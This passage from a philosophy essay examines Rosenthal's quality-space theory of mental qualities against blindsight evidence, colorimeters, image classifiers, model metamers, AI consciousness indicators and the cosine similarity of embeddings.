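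Rosenthal also relies on blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, may deny seeing anything in part of their visual field and still guess well about what is there. He includes colour among the things they can guess. The evidence for colour is weaker than the evidence for movement or position, and *Wavelength sensitivity in blindsight* describes it as controversial. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, a patient, SL, had to say whether stimuli in her blind area were red or green. With strong colours, she reported no experience of the colour on 42 per cent of trials and was right on 50.2 per cent of those. On the other trials she reported a brief glimpse and was right 51.2 per cent of the time. Neither figure is reliably above chance. Because injuries differ, one patient's results cannot show that others lack the ability,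 but colour blindsight is weak support for a general claim.

Researchers have tried to produce blindsight in healthy people by magnetically stimulating the visual cortex, and some have reported unconscious discrimination of colour. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* used a measure unaffected by people's reluctance to say "I saw it", and on that measure the apparently unconscious vision was conscious. The apparent unconscious vision was equally good in control conditions, where the visual cortex was not disrupted.

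### Did the person perceive it?

The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that experiments of this sort have established unconscious perception, for two reasons. People who report seeing nothing may have had an experience too faint to meet their standard for reporting one. And even if they had no experience, a response in their brains does not show that *they* perceived the stimulus. Phillips thinks that perception has to belong to the individual, and that a response does not belong to her if she cannot use it in deciding what to do.

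The usual experimental designs each leave one of these problems open. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* distinguishes two uses of forced choices, in which people must pick an answer even if they feel they are guessing. Norman and colleagues treated success in detecting the disc as a sign of awareness, so they needed their participants to fail. They did, which makes it easier for Phillips to say that only a part of the brain registered the disc. Beauny and colleagues needed people to succeed while reporting no awareness of the scene's category, because they treated success as a sign of processing. These people were plainly doing the task themselves, but they may have been faintly aware of what they saw.

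Phillips argues that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. *Seeing without Seeing?* supports a similar view with evidence from a patient, GR, and notes that most earlier researchers had asked patients only whether or not they saw the stimulus, which left them no way to report a vague impression. But according to *The nature of blindsight*, patients are better at choosing between two alternatives than at saying whether anything is there, even after corrections for the difference between the tasks. A reluctance to say "yes" would not explain this. The same review describes a patient, GY, who could respond correctly to stimuli he was not aware of, but who fell to chance when told to give the opposite response, for example "right" for an arrow pointing left. This suggests that his discrimination was unconscious, which counts against Phillips's first problem, and that he could not put it to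 a new purpose, as the second problem predicts.

Rosenthal argues against explaining such cases by subpersonal processing, which is brain activity that is not a mental state of the person. If such processing explained unconscious discrimination, he writes, "it could as easily explain conscious discrimination as well". Conscious mental qualities would then play no role in perception, which he finds hard to accept.

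The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that discrimination could happen without conscious qualities to the claim that it does. A reflex can straighten someone's leg without any decision, but her decision still plays a part when she kicks a ball. Similarly, subpersonal processing might be enough for a lucky guess or a small gain in speed, while conscious qualities let people do other things with what they see, such as following the reversed instruction given to GY.

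Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) make a more modest argument in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*. They point out that people make largely the same discriminations with and without awareness, and infer that the same properties are involved in both cases. They present the step from discriminations to qualities as an inference to the best explanation. Put this way, the claim can be tested. They say that experimenters can measure JNDs for stimuli that people feel they are only guessing about, so one could build a quality space from unconscious discriminations and compare it with the conscious one. Fleming and Shea list it as an open question whether the two kinds of space differ systematically. If they did, the case for a single set of qualities would be much weaker.

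### The same argument applied to the instrument

Rosenthal's argument about idleness also works with a colorimeter in place of the unaware person. Voltages explain how the colorimeter discriminates colours, and nobody thinks they need to be mental. If non-mental states can explain the colorimeter's discriminations, they could as easily explain Ann's, and her mental qualities would be idle. To avoid this, Rosenthal has to say either that the colorimeter has mental qualities too, or that similar discriminations can have different explanations in Ann and in the instrument. If he says the second, a critic can ask why Ann's own discriminations cannot also have different explanations when she is aware of a colour and when she is not.

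Rosenthal could naturally reply that Ann is one perceiver in both cases and the colorimeter is not a perceiver at all. This works if unaware discriminations are hers. Phillips denies that they are, so Rosenthal needs an account of what makes a discrimination belong to someone. On that account, the discriminations of Norman's participants must count as their own, even though they did not know there was a disc, could not detect it when they tried, and did not deliberately use it for anything. Each of these concessions removes an obvious reason for excluding the colorimeter.

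He could instead accept that the colorimeter has mental qualities. On his theory a mental quality need not be conscious, so a colorimeter with a red quality would not see red in the sense that matters to most people. Young and colleagues come close to allowing this when they say that qualities depend on the discriminations which the perceptual apparatus, "whatever it may be", makes possible. But then having a mental quality amounts to very little. Quality-space theory was meant to describe the red in seeing red, and if a paint shop's instrument has that too, nearly everything puzzling about seeing red is left for the theory of consciousness to explain.

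Chalmers was prepared to consider much more than this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he asked what it might be like to be a thermostat. A thermostat has three relevant states, which lead to heating, cooling or neither. Chalmers observed that there is no obvious point at which experience should stop as we move from people to simpler animals, and he thought that a thermostat might have a very simple kind of experience. He said that anyone who finds this crazy should explain why it is. Rosenthal has an explanation, because on his theory a thermostat has no conscious states if it has no thoughts about its own states, and it has none. A thermostat would also be a poor candidate for having qualities. It sorts all temperatures into three groups that do not overlap, like the groups of the rounded checksum, so its responses fix no graded order.

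A thermometer does better in this respect, and Fleming and Shea use one to explain what a quality space might be. The height of the mercury stands for a temperature, and the possible heights form an organised system, but a single reading does not represent its relations to all the others. On what they call the "instantiated relations" version of the quality-space hypothesis, conscious experience is similar, in that people experience only the relations among the colours they are actually seeing. On the "whole-structure" version, how one colour looks depends on the entire space, including colours that are absent. Their analogy for this version is the blue dot on a smartphone map, which shows where someone is in relation to every other place on the screen. On this version, a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as any particular colour.

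The two versions give different results for the device that would jam Ann's visual system if sample 14 appeared. On the whole-structure version, the device could change how sample 12 looks to her now. Fleming and Shea read Rosenthal as accepting only the other version. Both versions concern which relations appear in a conscious creature's experience, so neither supports the claim that thermometers have experiences. The analogy does show that it is easy to have states with an orderly structure of similarities, since even a tube of mercury has them.

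### Requiring a perceiver

Young and colleagues define mental qualities as the psychological properties by which a creature distinguishes stimuli. The words "psychological" and "creature" could exclude instruments, but only if there is some independent way to tell which discriminating systems are creatures with a psychology.

In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal argue that perceiving a dog as a dog takes concepts, while perceiving a red patch takes only a mental quality. On this view, infants who cannot yet track an object by its colour can still have colour qualities. So can fish and jumping spiders, and Berger and Rosenthal think these animals clearly do.

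The philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from the mere registration of information, as happens in the retina, and one might suspect that mental qualities only register information. Berger and Rosenthal answer that qualities can be accurate or inaccurate, since a red quality is accurate only if something red caused it. This answer does not separate a spider from a colorimeter, because a colorimeter with a stained filter can read "red" when its sample is grey. Burge identifies perception by constancy, the ability to register the same colour or size under changing conditions. Norman's participants pass that test even for a disc they cannot see, which favours Rosenthal against Phillips. The camera that corrects its white balance may also pass a weak version of the test.

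Berger and Rosenthal also mention that mental qualities connect with other mental states in ways that resemble inference. A colorimeter has no mental states for its readings to connect with. Appealing to these connections is probably the best way to explain what "psychological" means, but then having even one mental quality requires already having a mind, so we would first need some account of minds.

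One could also disqualify the instrument by its origin. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Fred Dretske held that a state represents a property if it has the function of supplying information about that property. A speedometer has such a function because its designers gave it one. The senses got theirs from evolution, and Dretske thought that only natural functions could make a state an experience. He also required the state to serve a system that can learn from it. Berger and Rosenthal count him among those who reject mental qualities, because he located the qualities in the objects people perceive, but someone who accepts mental qualities could adopt his condition.

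It would exclude the colorimeter. It would also exclude an exact physical copy of Ann that came together by chance a moment ago, as Dretske accepted. The copy would tell apart all the colours that Ann can, by the same means, but would have no colour qualities. This is hard to combine with Rosenthal's method, because testing what someone can tell apart doesn't show where her abilities came from.

Rosenthal could also argue from the conscious case. We know that conscious discrimination works by mental qualities, and unaware discrimination in the same person is similar enough to justify the same explanation. A colorimeter never discriminates consciously, so this argument doesn't apply to it. But if spiders have no thoughts about their own states, then on Rosenthal's theory they never discriminate consciously either, and their qualities would need some other justification. He could appeal to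 the resemblance between their eyes and brains and ours, which would make biology part of the case for qualities.

### Requiring use

A colorimeter most obviously lacks any use for its readings, which matter only to the printer who looks at the display. One could therefore say that a system has mental qualities only if it has a use for its own readings.

If any use of the information counts, the condition is too easy to meet. When someone connects the colorimeter to a machine that adds pigment until a paint matches a target, its readings control what the whole apparatus does. A thermostat uses its states in the same sense. A stricter condition would require flexible use, so that the system could use the same information for purposes not fixed in advance. But GY failed this test when he had to reverse his responses, and an unseen disc that speeds up a button press isn't serving any purpose.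 A condition strict enough to exclude the paint mixer would therefore also exclude the unaware discriminations, which would concede the argument to Phillips.

Applying the condition to kinds of state instead of single occurrences would help. The state that the hidden disc produced in Norman's participants was of no use to them on that occasion, but if a visible blue surface produces the same kind of state, they use that kind constantly, in choosing clothes or ripe fruit. The paint mixer never uses its voltages this widely. This version would let Rosenthal keep attributing unconscious qualities to people, and probably to spiders, which hunt and flee by sight. The count of JNDs would still determine which quality a state has, but no longer whether it has one. However, an engineer could connect the colorimeter to more and more machines, each using the readings for a different job, and the condition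 doesn't specify how many would make the voltages mental qualities.

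## A trained image classifier: what it tells apart and how finely

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a category, such as "tulip" or "fire engine". Unlike a colorimeter, which does not use its own readings, a classifier uses nearly all the numbers inside it, because each stage of the calculation works on the results of the previous one. Modern classifiers are neural networks. Instead of writing their rules by hand, engineers start with random numbers and adjust them gradually, using many labelled photographs, until the network outputs the right categories.

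VGG16, a much-studied image classifier, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, so its input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position the program multiplies the values under the grid by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives large totals along edges. These totals, called activations, are the input to the next layer, which has its own filters. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each small block. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet collection of photographs. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the label is the category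 with the highest number.

### Labels, scores and activations

Which pictures such a program can tell apart depends on which of its numbers we treat as its response. If we use the label, it sorts all possible pictures into at most 1,000 non-overlapping groups. Two photographs labelled "tulip" match, and both differ from one labelled "fire engine", but the labels alone do not show that a tulip is closer to a rose than to a fire engine.

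If we compare images by their scores, two photographs of tulips will almost always differ. For example, one might get 0.91 for "tulip" and the other 0.84. The scores also seem to give a graded order, because a tulip that looks a little like a rose tends to get a higher score for "rose" than a fire engine does.

We could also use the activations, which give a different space for each layer. If two pictures produce exactly the same activations in one layer, they also produce the same activations in every later layer, the same scores and the same label, because these are all computed from that layer's activations alone. But two pictures with the same label can differ in the early layers. A single network therefore has a coarse space of labels, a finer space of scores and a series of still finer spaces of activations.

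Rosenthal's test does not clearly favour any of these. Priming cannot help, because a plain classifier processes each picture from scratch, so one picture cannot affect the response to the next. The classifier also never compares two pictures. A researcher does this by running the network twice and subtracting the numbers. The condition of mediation narrows the choice somewhat. If later layers discard a difference among early activations, that difference does not affect the output, and counting it as something the network tells apart would be like counting the warmth of Ann's retina.

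### A threshold needs noise

People have thresholds because their internal responses to a stimulus are noisy. Psychologists use d′ (d-prime) to measure how well someone can tell two stimuli apart. It is the difference between the average responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose one grey produces an average response of 10, a lighter grey produces 12, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Then d′ is 1, and someone who sees both greys and has to pick the lighter one will be right about 76 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation fell to 0.5, d′ would be 4 and they would almost never be wrong.

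A classifier running on a stored picture has no noise, so it gives the same scores every time. Any difference between two pictures' scores, however small, therefore separates them perfectly. The only limit is rounding, since computers commonly store such numbers to about seven significant digits. The same network would tell pictures apart less finely if it used fewer digits, and few people would want a network's qualities to depend on how its numbers are rounded.

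The checksum program also separated every pair of files, but its codes had no graded order. With a network, a small change to a picture usually makes a small change in the scores. These scores give distances between pictures, but the network has no just noticeable difference (JND) to use as the unit. A researcher can set a unit by counting two pictures as different if their scores differ by more than some amount.

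The size of that amount may not matter much, because halving it roughly doubles every count of steps, so the proportions stay about the same. But the researcher also has to choose which numbers to apply it to. Suppose a network has only two categories, and three pictures have raw scores for "tulip" that exceed their scores for "rose" by 0, 2 and 6. By raw scores, the last two pictures are twice as far apart as the first two. Softmax leaves the network's labels unchanged but turns the numbers for "tulip" into 0.500, 0.881 and 0.998, which puts the first two pictures more than three times as far apart as the last two.

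This reopens the triviality objection in a limited form. The shuffled colour circle failed because Ann's thresholds are facts about her that no theorist chooses. But with a noiseless network, part of the similarity relation comes from a rule the researcher chooses.

One remedy is to give the network real noise. A classifier connected to a camera receives slightly different readings from shot to shot, so it will sometimes give an object near the boundary between two categories one label and sometimes the other. The camera and network together then have thresholds, as a colorimeter does. Some researchers also build noise into the network itself. Both kinds of system have measurable JNDs, though in the first kind they partly depend on the camera.

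### Predicting which changes people will notice

Researchers who compare networks with people usually assume some noise in the network's responses. The networks in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) are deterministic, so the researchers calculate as if the output contained random noise. This lets them use Fisher information, which measures how much a noisy response reveals about small changes in the input.

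With a single response and noise of variance 1, the Fisher information is the square of the response's slope, as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains. If a unit's activation rises by 4 for each step of grey, the information is 16. The threshold is at least a constant divided by the square root of the information, which is a quarter of a step if the constant is 1. A quarter of a step changes the activation by one standard deviation of the noise, so d′ is 1. Where the activation rises by only 1 per step, the threshold is at least a whole step.

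Each pixel value in a picture can change, so the Fisher information is a matrix with one row and one column per value. If *f* is the function from pixels to activations, and the noise is the same in every unit and independent between units, the matrix is J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x), which depends only on the slopes of the activations. For each picture, it gives thresholds that form a many-dimensional version of MacAdam's ellipses. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* uses the same mathematics, but the noise in its colour model comes from the random firing of nerve cells.

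Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) turned this into an experiment in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. For a given picture and network layer, they calculated which small change should be easiest to notice and which should be hardest. These changes are the eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The predicted threshold for noticing each one is at least β/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue and β depends on the amount of noise. If the eigenvalues are 10,000 and 1, the hard change should need to be 100 times stronger than the easy one before people notice it. The unknown β cancels out of this ratio.

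The matrix is too big to store, so the researchers started with random noise, multiplied it by the matrix and rescaled it, and repeated this until the pattern stopped changing. They did this for six photographs and six layers of VGG16. Ten people then saw each photograph and a distorted copy for a second each and said which looked more distorted. The strength of the distortion varied over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which people were right 75 per cent of the time. The better a layer matches human vision, the larger the ratio between people's thresholds for the changes that are hardest and easiest for that layer to detect.

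Two of the earlier layers did best. In deeper layers, the changes that should have been easiest to notice became easier to notice, but the changes that should have been hardest generally did too. People could plainly see differences that the deep layers barely responded to.

Berardino and colleagues also trained models on a database of people's ratings of distorted pictures. A generic network with 436,908 adjustable parameters predicted held-out ratings with a correlation of 0.86. A model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, reached 0.82 with only 12 parameters. But when 19 people looked at the changes that each model picked out, the small model predicted much better what they noticed. This gives Rosenthal some support against those who would build quality spaces from similarity ratings, since models that fit the ratings about equally well can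 differ greatly in which changes they make discriminable.

Feather and colleagues point out that the test looks only at the two extreme changes, so two models could agree on those and disagree on everything in between. Their own method searches for the pair of changes on which a group of models disagrees most. They stress that systems with similar overall arrangements of pictures can have very different sensitivities to small changes. If similarity depends on how many JNDs lie between stimuli, a match in the overall arrangement is not enough, because every large distance is made of small steps.

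The assumed noise can also distort the small steps, and this distortion does not cancel out. Suppose that making a picture more orange raises unit A by 1 per step, and making it brighter raises unit B by 1 per step. With equal noise, both thresholds are one step. If we then multiply all the weights leading into B by 10 and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10, the scores stay the same for every picture, because replacing negative totals with zero works the same way at any scale. But B now rises by 10 per step, so with the same assumed noise the threshold for brightness is a tenth of a step. Two networks with identical outputs therefore have different spaces of JNDs. In a brain, the noise in each cell can be measured, so researchers don't have to assume it.

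### Adversarial examples and metamers

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the first famous mismatch between people and classifiers. They found changes to photographs that people could not see but that made networks mislabel them, sometimes with a label far from the original in meaning. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The network responds differently to two pictures that look the same to a person.

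Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite mismatch, pictures that look different to people but produce nearly the same activations in a network. They recorded the activations a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a pure noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. They call the result a model metamer, by analogy with the metamers of colour vision.

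Participants sorted the pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers tested ten networks trained to recognise objects, with 22 people for the first five and 21 for the rest. Participants could usually recognise metamers from early stages. They recognised fewer from each later stage and were close to guessing at the last ones, where many metamers looked like static. The networks still gave these metamers the same labels as the original photographs.

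Two networks trained to recognise spoken words failed in the same way. Twenty people heard two-second clips and picked the word in each from 793 possibilities. Metamers from the networks' late stages mostly sounded like noise. Networks trained without category labels did no better, and neither did networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which rely more on shape.

Feather and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. This made metamers easier to recognise, though those from late stages were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the ones that best resisted adversarial examples did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

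| Pair of pictures | People | Network's label | Early activations | Late activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph and its adversarial version | same | different | almost the same | different |
| A photograph and its late-stage metamer | different | same | different | almost the same |

A metamer's late activations correlate with the photograph's at close to 1 but are not identical, so a noiseless network does separate the two. Feather and colleagues therefore had to decide what counts as a match. They required the activations to be far more alike than those of random pairs of photographs and the label to be the same. This standard is the researchers' choice, though a reasonable one, and the mismatch is so large that a somewhat different standard would hardly remove it.

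*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) starts with a photograph rather than noise and changes it in directions defined by a network until people notice. The network was an adversarially trained ResNet50, another standard classifier. The researchers summarised the activations of an early, a middle and a late layer for 1,000 photographs and extracted three main ways in which these summaries vary. Eight people saw the original and the altered picture in random order, each for a fifth of a second, then saw one of the two again and said which it was. The program made new pictures during the experiment, with larger changes after mistakes and smaller ones after two correct answers in a row.

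With the pictures four degrees from the centre of gaze, the average threshold was 50.7 for the early layer, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.17 for the late one. The units are the standard deviations of each summary across photographs, and they may not be comparable between layers. Kamao and colleagues therefore measured how different the pictures at threshold were from the originals, and the early layer again required the largest changes. They conclude that the network matches people less well in its early than in its late processing.

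That seems to contradict the results for VGG16, where an early layer predicted thresholds better than deep ones, and for the metamers, which became unrecognisable only at later stages. Differences between the networks and the summaries may explain some of the conflict, but the experiments also measure different things. Kamao and colleagues show that people notice small changes in directions to which late layers respond. With late-stage metamers, people notice a huge change to which a late layer hardly responds. A space could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

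Kamao and colleagues also state that even a slight shift in one of these directions breaks the match for the network. Their experiment therefore gives 54 thresholds for each person, one for each combination of layer, direction and position, and none for the network. They treat a lower human threshold as a sign of better alignment because the network's limit is effectively zero everywhere.

### Networks with random weights

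An untrained network, with random weights, also gives different activations to almost any two pictures. It responds to new pictures, its inner states produce its outputs, and it processes every picture by the same procedure. It therefore passes the tests that excluded the bicycle lock, the table of 100 samples, the eyelashes and the full colour table. If perfect separation were enough for discrimination, training would add nothing to the network's capacity to discriminate.

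Training does add some organisation. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares a small network before and after it learns to distinguish cats from cars. It reduces each picture's 16 activations to a point on a two-dimensional map, then checks whether the picture's nearest neighbour belongs to the same category. It does for 78 per cent of pictures with the trained network and about 62 per cent with the untrained one.

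Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they calculated how similar every pair of photographs was and reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it appeared in the other models, with 0 for chance. The highest score was 0.54. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random numbers all scored close to 0.

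The shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food. Volunteers who looked at the highest-scoring pictures for each dimension judged 80 per cent of the most widely shared dimensions to be at least partly about meaning. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted people's similarity judgements and activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

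Training may add very little for colour. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) examines whether similarity measures based on network activations match people's judgements of the colours, sizes and shapes used in charts. For colour, networks with random weights did only slightly worse than trained ones. The paper concludes that the measures may not capture perceived colour similarity effectively. The gap may be small because pixel values already put orange between red and yellow, and random filters largely preserve that order.

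This is awkward for anyone who wants to attribute mental qualities to a classifier. Learning to classify objects seems to give networks mostly the grouping by kind, which on Berger and Rosenthal's view is a matter of concepts, not mental qualities. The ordering of colours, the standard example of a quality space, is nearly as good in an untrained network as in a trained one.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, found evidence that an untrained network resembles the primary visual cortex more closely than a network trained in the standard way. The study compared networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures. For each system, it tabulated how differently the system responded to every pair of pictures, then checked how well the tables agreed.

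The result did not hold up. Leutenegger has since added a notice that it depends on choices in the analysis, and *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces it to a convention for normalising responses, or rescaling them before comparison. Without the right correction, the tables mainly reflect how strongly each picture drives the network overall. A different analysis, which the researchers fixed in advance, put the trained network ahead in two collections of brain scans. In the second, which covered eight people, the untrained network never came out ahead under the standard normalisation.

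So the untrained network is the poorer model of early vision. The comparison also shows how much a similarity space can depend on the researcher when it is built directly from activations. Both tables came from the same two networks and the same pictures, but rescaling the numbers reversed which network looked more like a brain. Rescaling measurements of Ann's brain activity cannot reverse the order of her colours, because that order is based on her matches, which stay the same.

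### Smooth coding as an indicator of consciousness

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) derives a well-known checklist of 14 "indicator properties" for consciousness in AI from scientific theories of consciousness. One of them, "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'", is a version of the quality-space condition. Coding is sparse if relatively few units represent each quality, and smooth if it varies continuously instead of dividing stimuli into absolute categories.

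The indicator, sparse and smooth coding, comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, a relative of Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. On this theory, a perceptual state is conscious when a monitoring mechanism identifies it as a reliable sign of the world and not noise. Its supporters explain why conscious states feel the way they do by appealing to quality-space theory, citing Clark and Rosenthal. On that account, two experiences are similar to the extent that the system cannot discriminate them. To experience the red of a tulip, someone must implicitly grasp how close it is to the red of an apple and how far it is from the green of a leaf. The hypothesis is that this implicit grasp consists in sparse and smooth coding.

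Butlin and colleagues say the indicator may be "relatively readily met". All deep neural networks have smooth representation spaces, in which a continuous range of activations represents a range of inputs, and engineers can make the coding sparse with familiar techniques. They add that the spaces of existing networks may already resemble those of human vision, but note that later studies have complicated the evidence. The metamer results, published two months after their report, complicate it further.

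Every classifier in this section meets the smoothness condition, including those with random weights. Smoothness is also compatible with adversarial examples, because a network's activations can change continuously but very rapidly in directions where a person notices nothing. The condition does not require any thresholds, so a noiseless network can meet it even though the theory behind it defines similarity by what the system cannot discriminate. Another indicator on the list requires perception that is "generative, top-down or noisy". That requirement is meant to give the monitoring mechanism something to sort out, but a network also needs noise to have JNDs of its own.

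The condition would at least exclude the full colour table, which retrieves separate stored answers and has no continuous states between input and output. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, similarly treats a lookup table as a fixed point of minimal potential for consciousness, because it contains almost nothing for a theory to be about. He wants engineers to build AI to which theories of consciousness cannot apply, and one of his strategies is to design networks that fail the necessary conditions of the leading theories. If smooth coding is one of those conditions, this strategy would mean giving up a feature that all deep networks share.

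Butlin and colleagues do not claim that smooth coding makes anything conscious, and their 2023 report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. Supporters of the monitoring theory regard qualities as necessary for consciousness and say no existing system meets all their conditions. An indicator that nearly everything meets can still rule out systems that don't, but meeting it is weak evidence of consciousness.

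*Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on the indicator method, gives a formula that shows how weakly smooth coding supports the claim that a classifier is conscious. After one observes an indicator, the odds that a system is conscious are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the indicator in a conscious system divided by the probability of finding it in one that is not. If all deep networks code smoothly whether or not they are conscious, the ratio among them is 1, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 99 that a particular classifier is conscious should keep those odds after learning that its coding is smooth. The commentary itself argues that researchers cannot calibrate indicators for artificial systems, because doing so would take cases where they know both that the indicator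 is present and whether the system is conscious.

Butlin and colleagues updated their approach in 2025. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, praise both versions but object that both assume computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Their own framework sorts theories by the level of description they treat as decisive, from outward behaviour down to the organism in its environment, and combines the evidence at each level with one's confidence in the theories. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that this range reflects how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability of consciousness.

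Other recent proposals test higher-order theories by checking whether a system monitors itself, and don't mention qualities. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) measures how well a system's confidence tracks whether its answers are right. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* recommends looking for representations of internal states as internal states, but adds that no single indicator is sufficient and that the absence of one controversial indicator is not decisive disproof. For Rosenthal, these tests would concern whether a state is conscious, which he treats as separate from what quality it has. A classifier that doesn't represent its own states would fail them but could still, on his view, have unconscious qualities, which leads back to the dilemma about the colorimeter.

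## Embedding models: similarity that can be computed and similarity that is used

An image classifier learns distances between pictures as a by-product of learning to assign labels, whereas engineers train an embedding model to get the distances. The network turns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a customer's viewing history, into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as mapping images to points in a space with many dimensions, where similar things, such as two sheep, lie close together. This sounds a lot like a quality space, and anyone with the embeddings can compute the distances in it.

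### How the distances arise

Many embedding models learn by contrast. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned pictures, using one network to embed the pictures and another to embed the captions. At each step, the training program scores every picture in a batch against every caption in the batch, then adjusts both networks so that matching pairs score higher and mismatched pairs score lower.

The score is usually cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow from the origin. It is the dot product of the two lists (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

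Suppose a picture of a tulip has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two other captions. The program divides these cosines by a "temperature", say 0.1, which exaggerates their differences. Softmax then turns the results into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training error for this picture is the negative logarithm of the first share, about 0.41. If training raises the first cosine to 0.6 and the others stay the same, the first share rises to 0.98 and the error falls to about 0.02.

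Training of this kind compares pictures only with captions. Pictures of tulips and roses end up close together if similar captions suit them, without anyone specifying that tulips look like roses. After training, people also calculate cosines between the embeddings of two pictures.

### A rescaling that changes the cosines and no prediction

The cosine similarity of two embeddings can be meaningless, depending on how the model learned. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this for a simple kind of product recommendation model in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The model gives every user and every item an embedding and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

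In an invented example with two dimensions, Cara's embedding is (1, 1) and Dan's is (1, −1). Film X's embedding is (2, 3), so the model predicts a score of 2 + 3 = 5 for Cara and 2 − 3 = −1 for Dan. If we multiply the first number in every viewer's embedding by 10 and the second by 0.1, and divide the numbers in every film's embedding by the same factors, every dot product stays the same.

| | Original | Rescaled |
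|---|---|---|
| Cara | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Dan | (1, −1) | (10, −0.1) |
| Film X | (2, 3) | (0.2, 30) |
| Film Y | (3, −2) | (0.3, −20) |
| Predicted scores for X (Cara, Dan) | 5, −1 | 5, −1 |
| Predicted scores for Y (Cara, Dan) | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Cosine of Cara and Dan | 0 | 0.9998 |
| Cosine of X and Y | 0 | −0.9998 |
| Cosine of Cara and X | 0.98 | 0.02 |

By cosine similarity, Cara and Dan now have almost identical tastes, although the model still predicts that she will love film X and he will dislike it. Multiplying by 0.1 and 10 instead would make them almost exact opposites. With multipliers *a* and *b*, their cosine is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which can take any value between −1 and 1.

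Engineers add a penalty for large numbers to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data, and whether training leaves this freedom depends on what the penalty applies to. If it applies to the products of the embeddings, it is the same for the original and the rescaled model, and nothing in training favours either. If it applies to the two sets of embeddings separately, rescaling raises it. In the example, the sum of the squares of all the viewers' and films' numbers rises from 30 to about 1,500. The penalty is smallest when both dimensions have the same stretch, which leaves the cosine of Cara and Dan at 0.

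The second kind of penalty makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether it also makes them the best measure of similarity, and it is hard to see why it should, since engineers choose a penalty to improve predictions. With the first kind, if the model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, so each item resembles only itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items from five known groups. Reasonable rescalings of one trained model gave very different results for which items were alike.

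The model's use of its embeddings does fix some relations. Suppose a third viewer, Eve, is at (1, 0), halfway between Cara and Dan. After rescaling she is at (10, 0), still halfway between them, and so are her predicted scores of 2 and 3. Stretching the dimensions always preserves betweenness, the relation that orange has to red and yellow. But it can reverse which of two neighbours is closer. Another viewer, Fay, at (0, 1), starts out at a distance of 1 from Cara, while Dan is at a distance of 2. After rescaling, Fay is 10 away from Cara and Dan only 0.2. The model's use of its embeddings doesn't settle whether Cara is more like Fay or more like Dan, so either answer reflects the observer's choice.

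Steck and colleagues suggest several remedies, one of which is to compare the predictions instead. Cara's scores are (5, 1) and Dan's are (−1, 5), so their cosine is 0 however anyone rescales the embeddings. This similarity reflects the model's behaviour, but it depends on the catalogue. If the company adds 100 films that both viewers score at 1, the cosine rises to 0.79. Counting just noticeable differences (JNDs) avoids this, because the number of JNDs between a red and an orange stays the same however many red samples there are.

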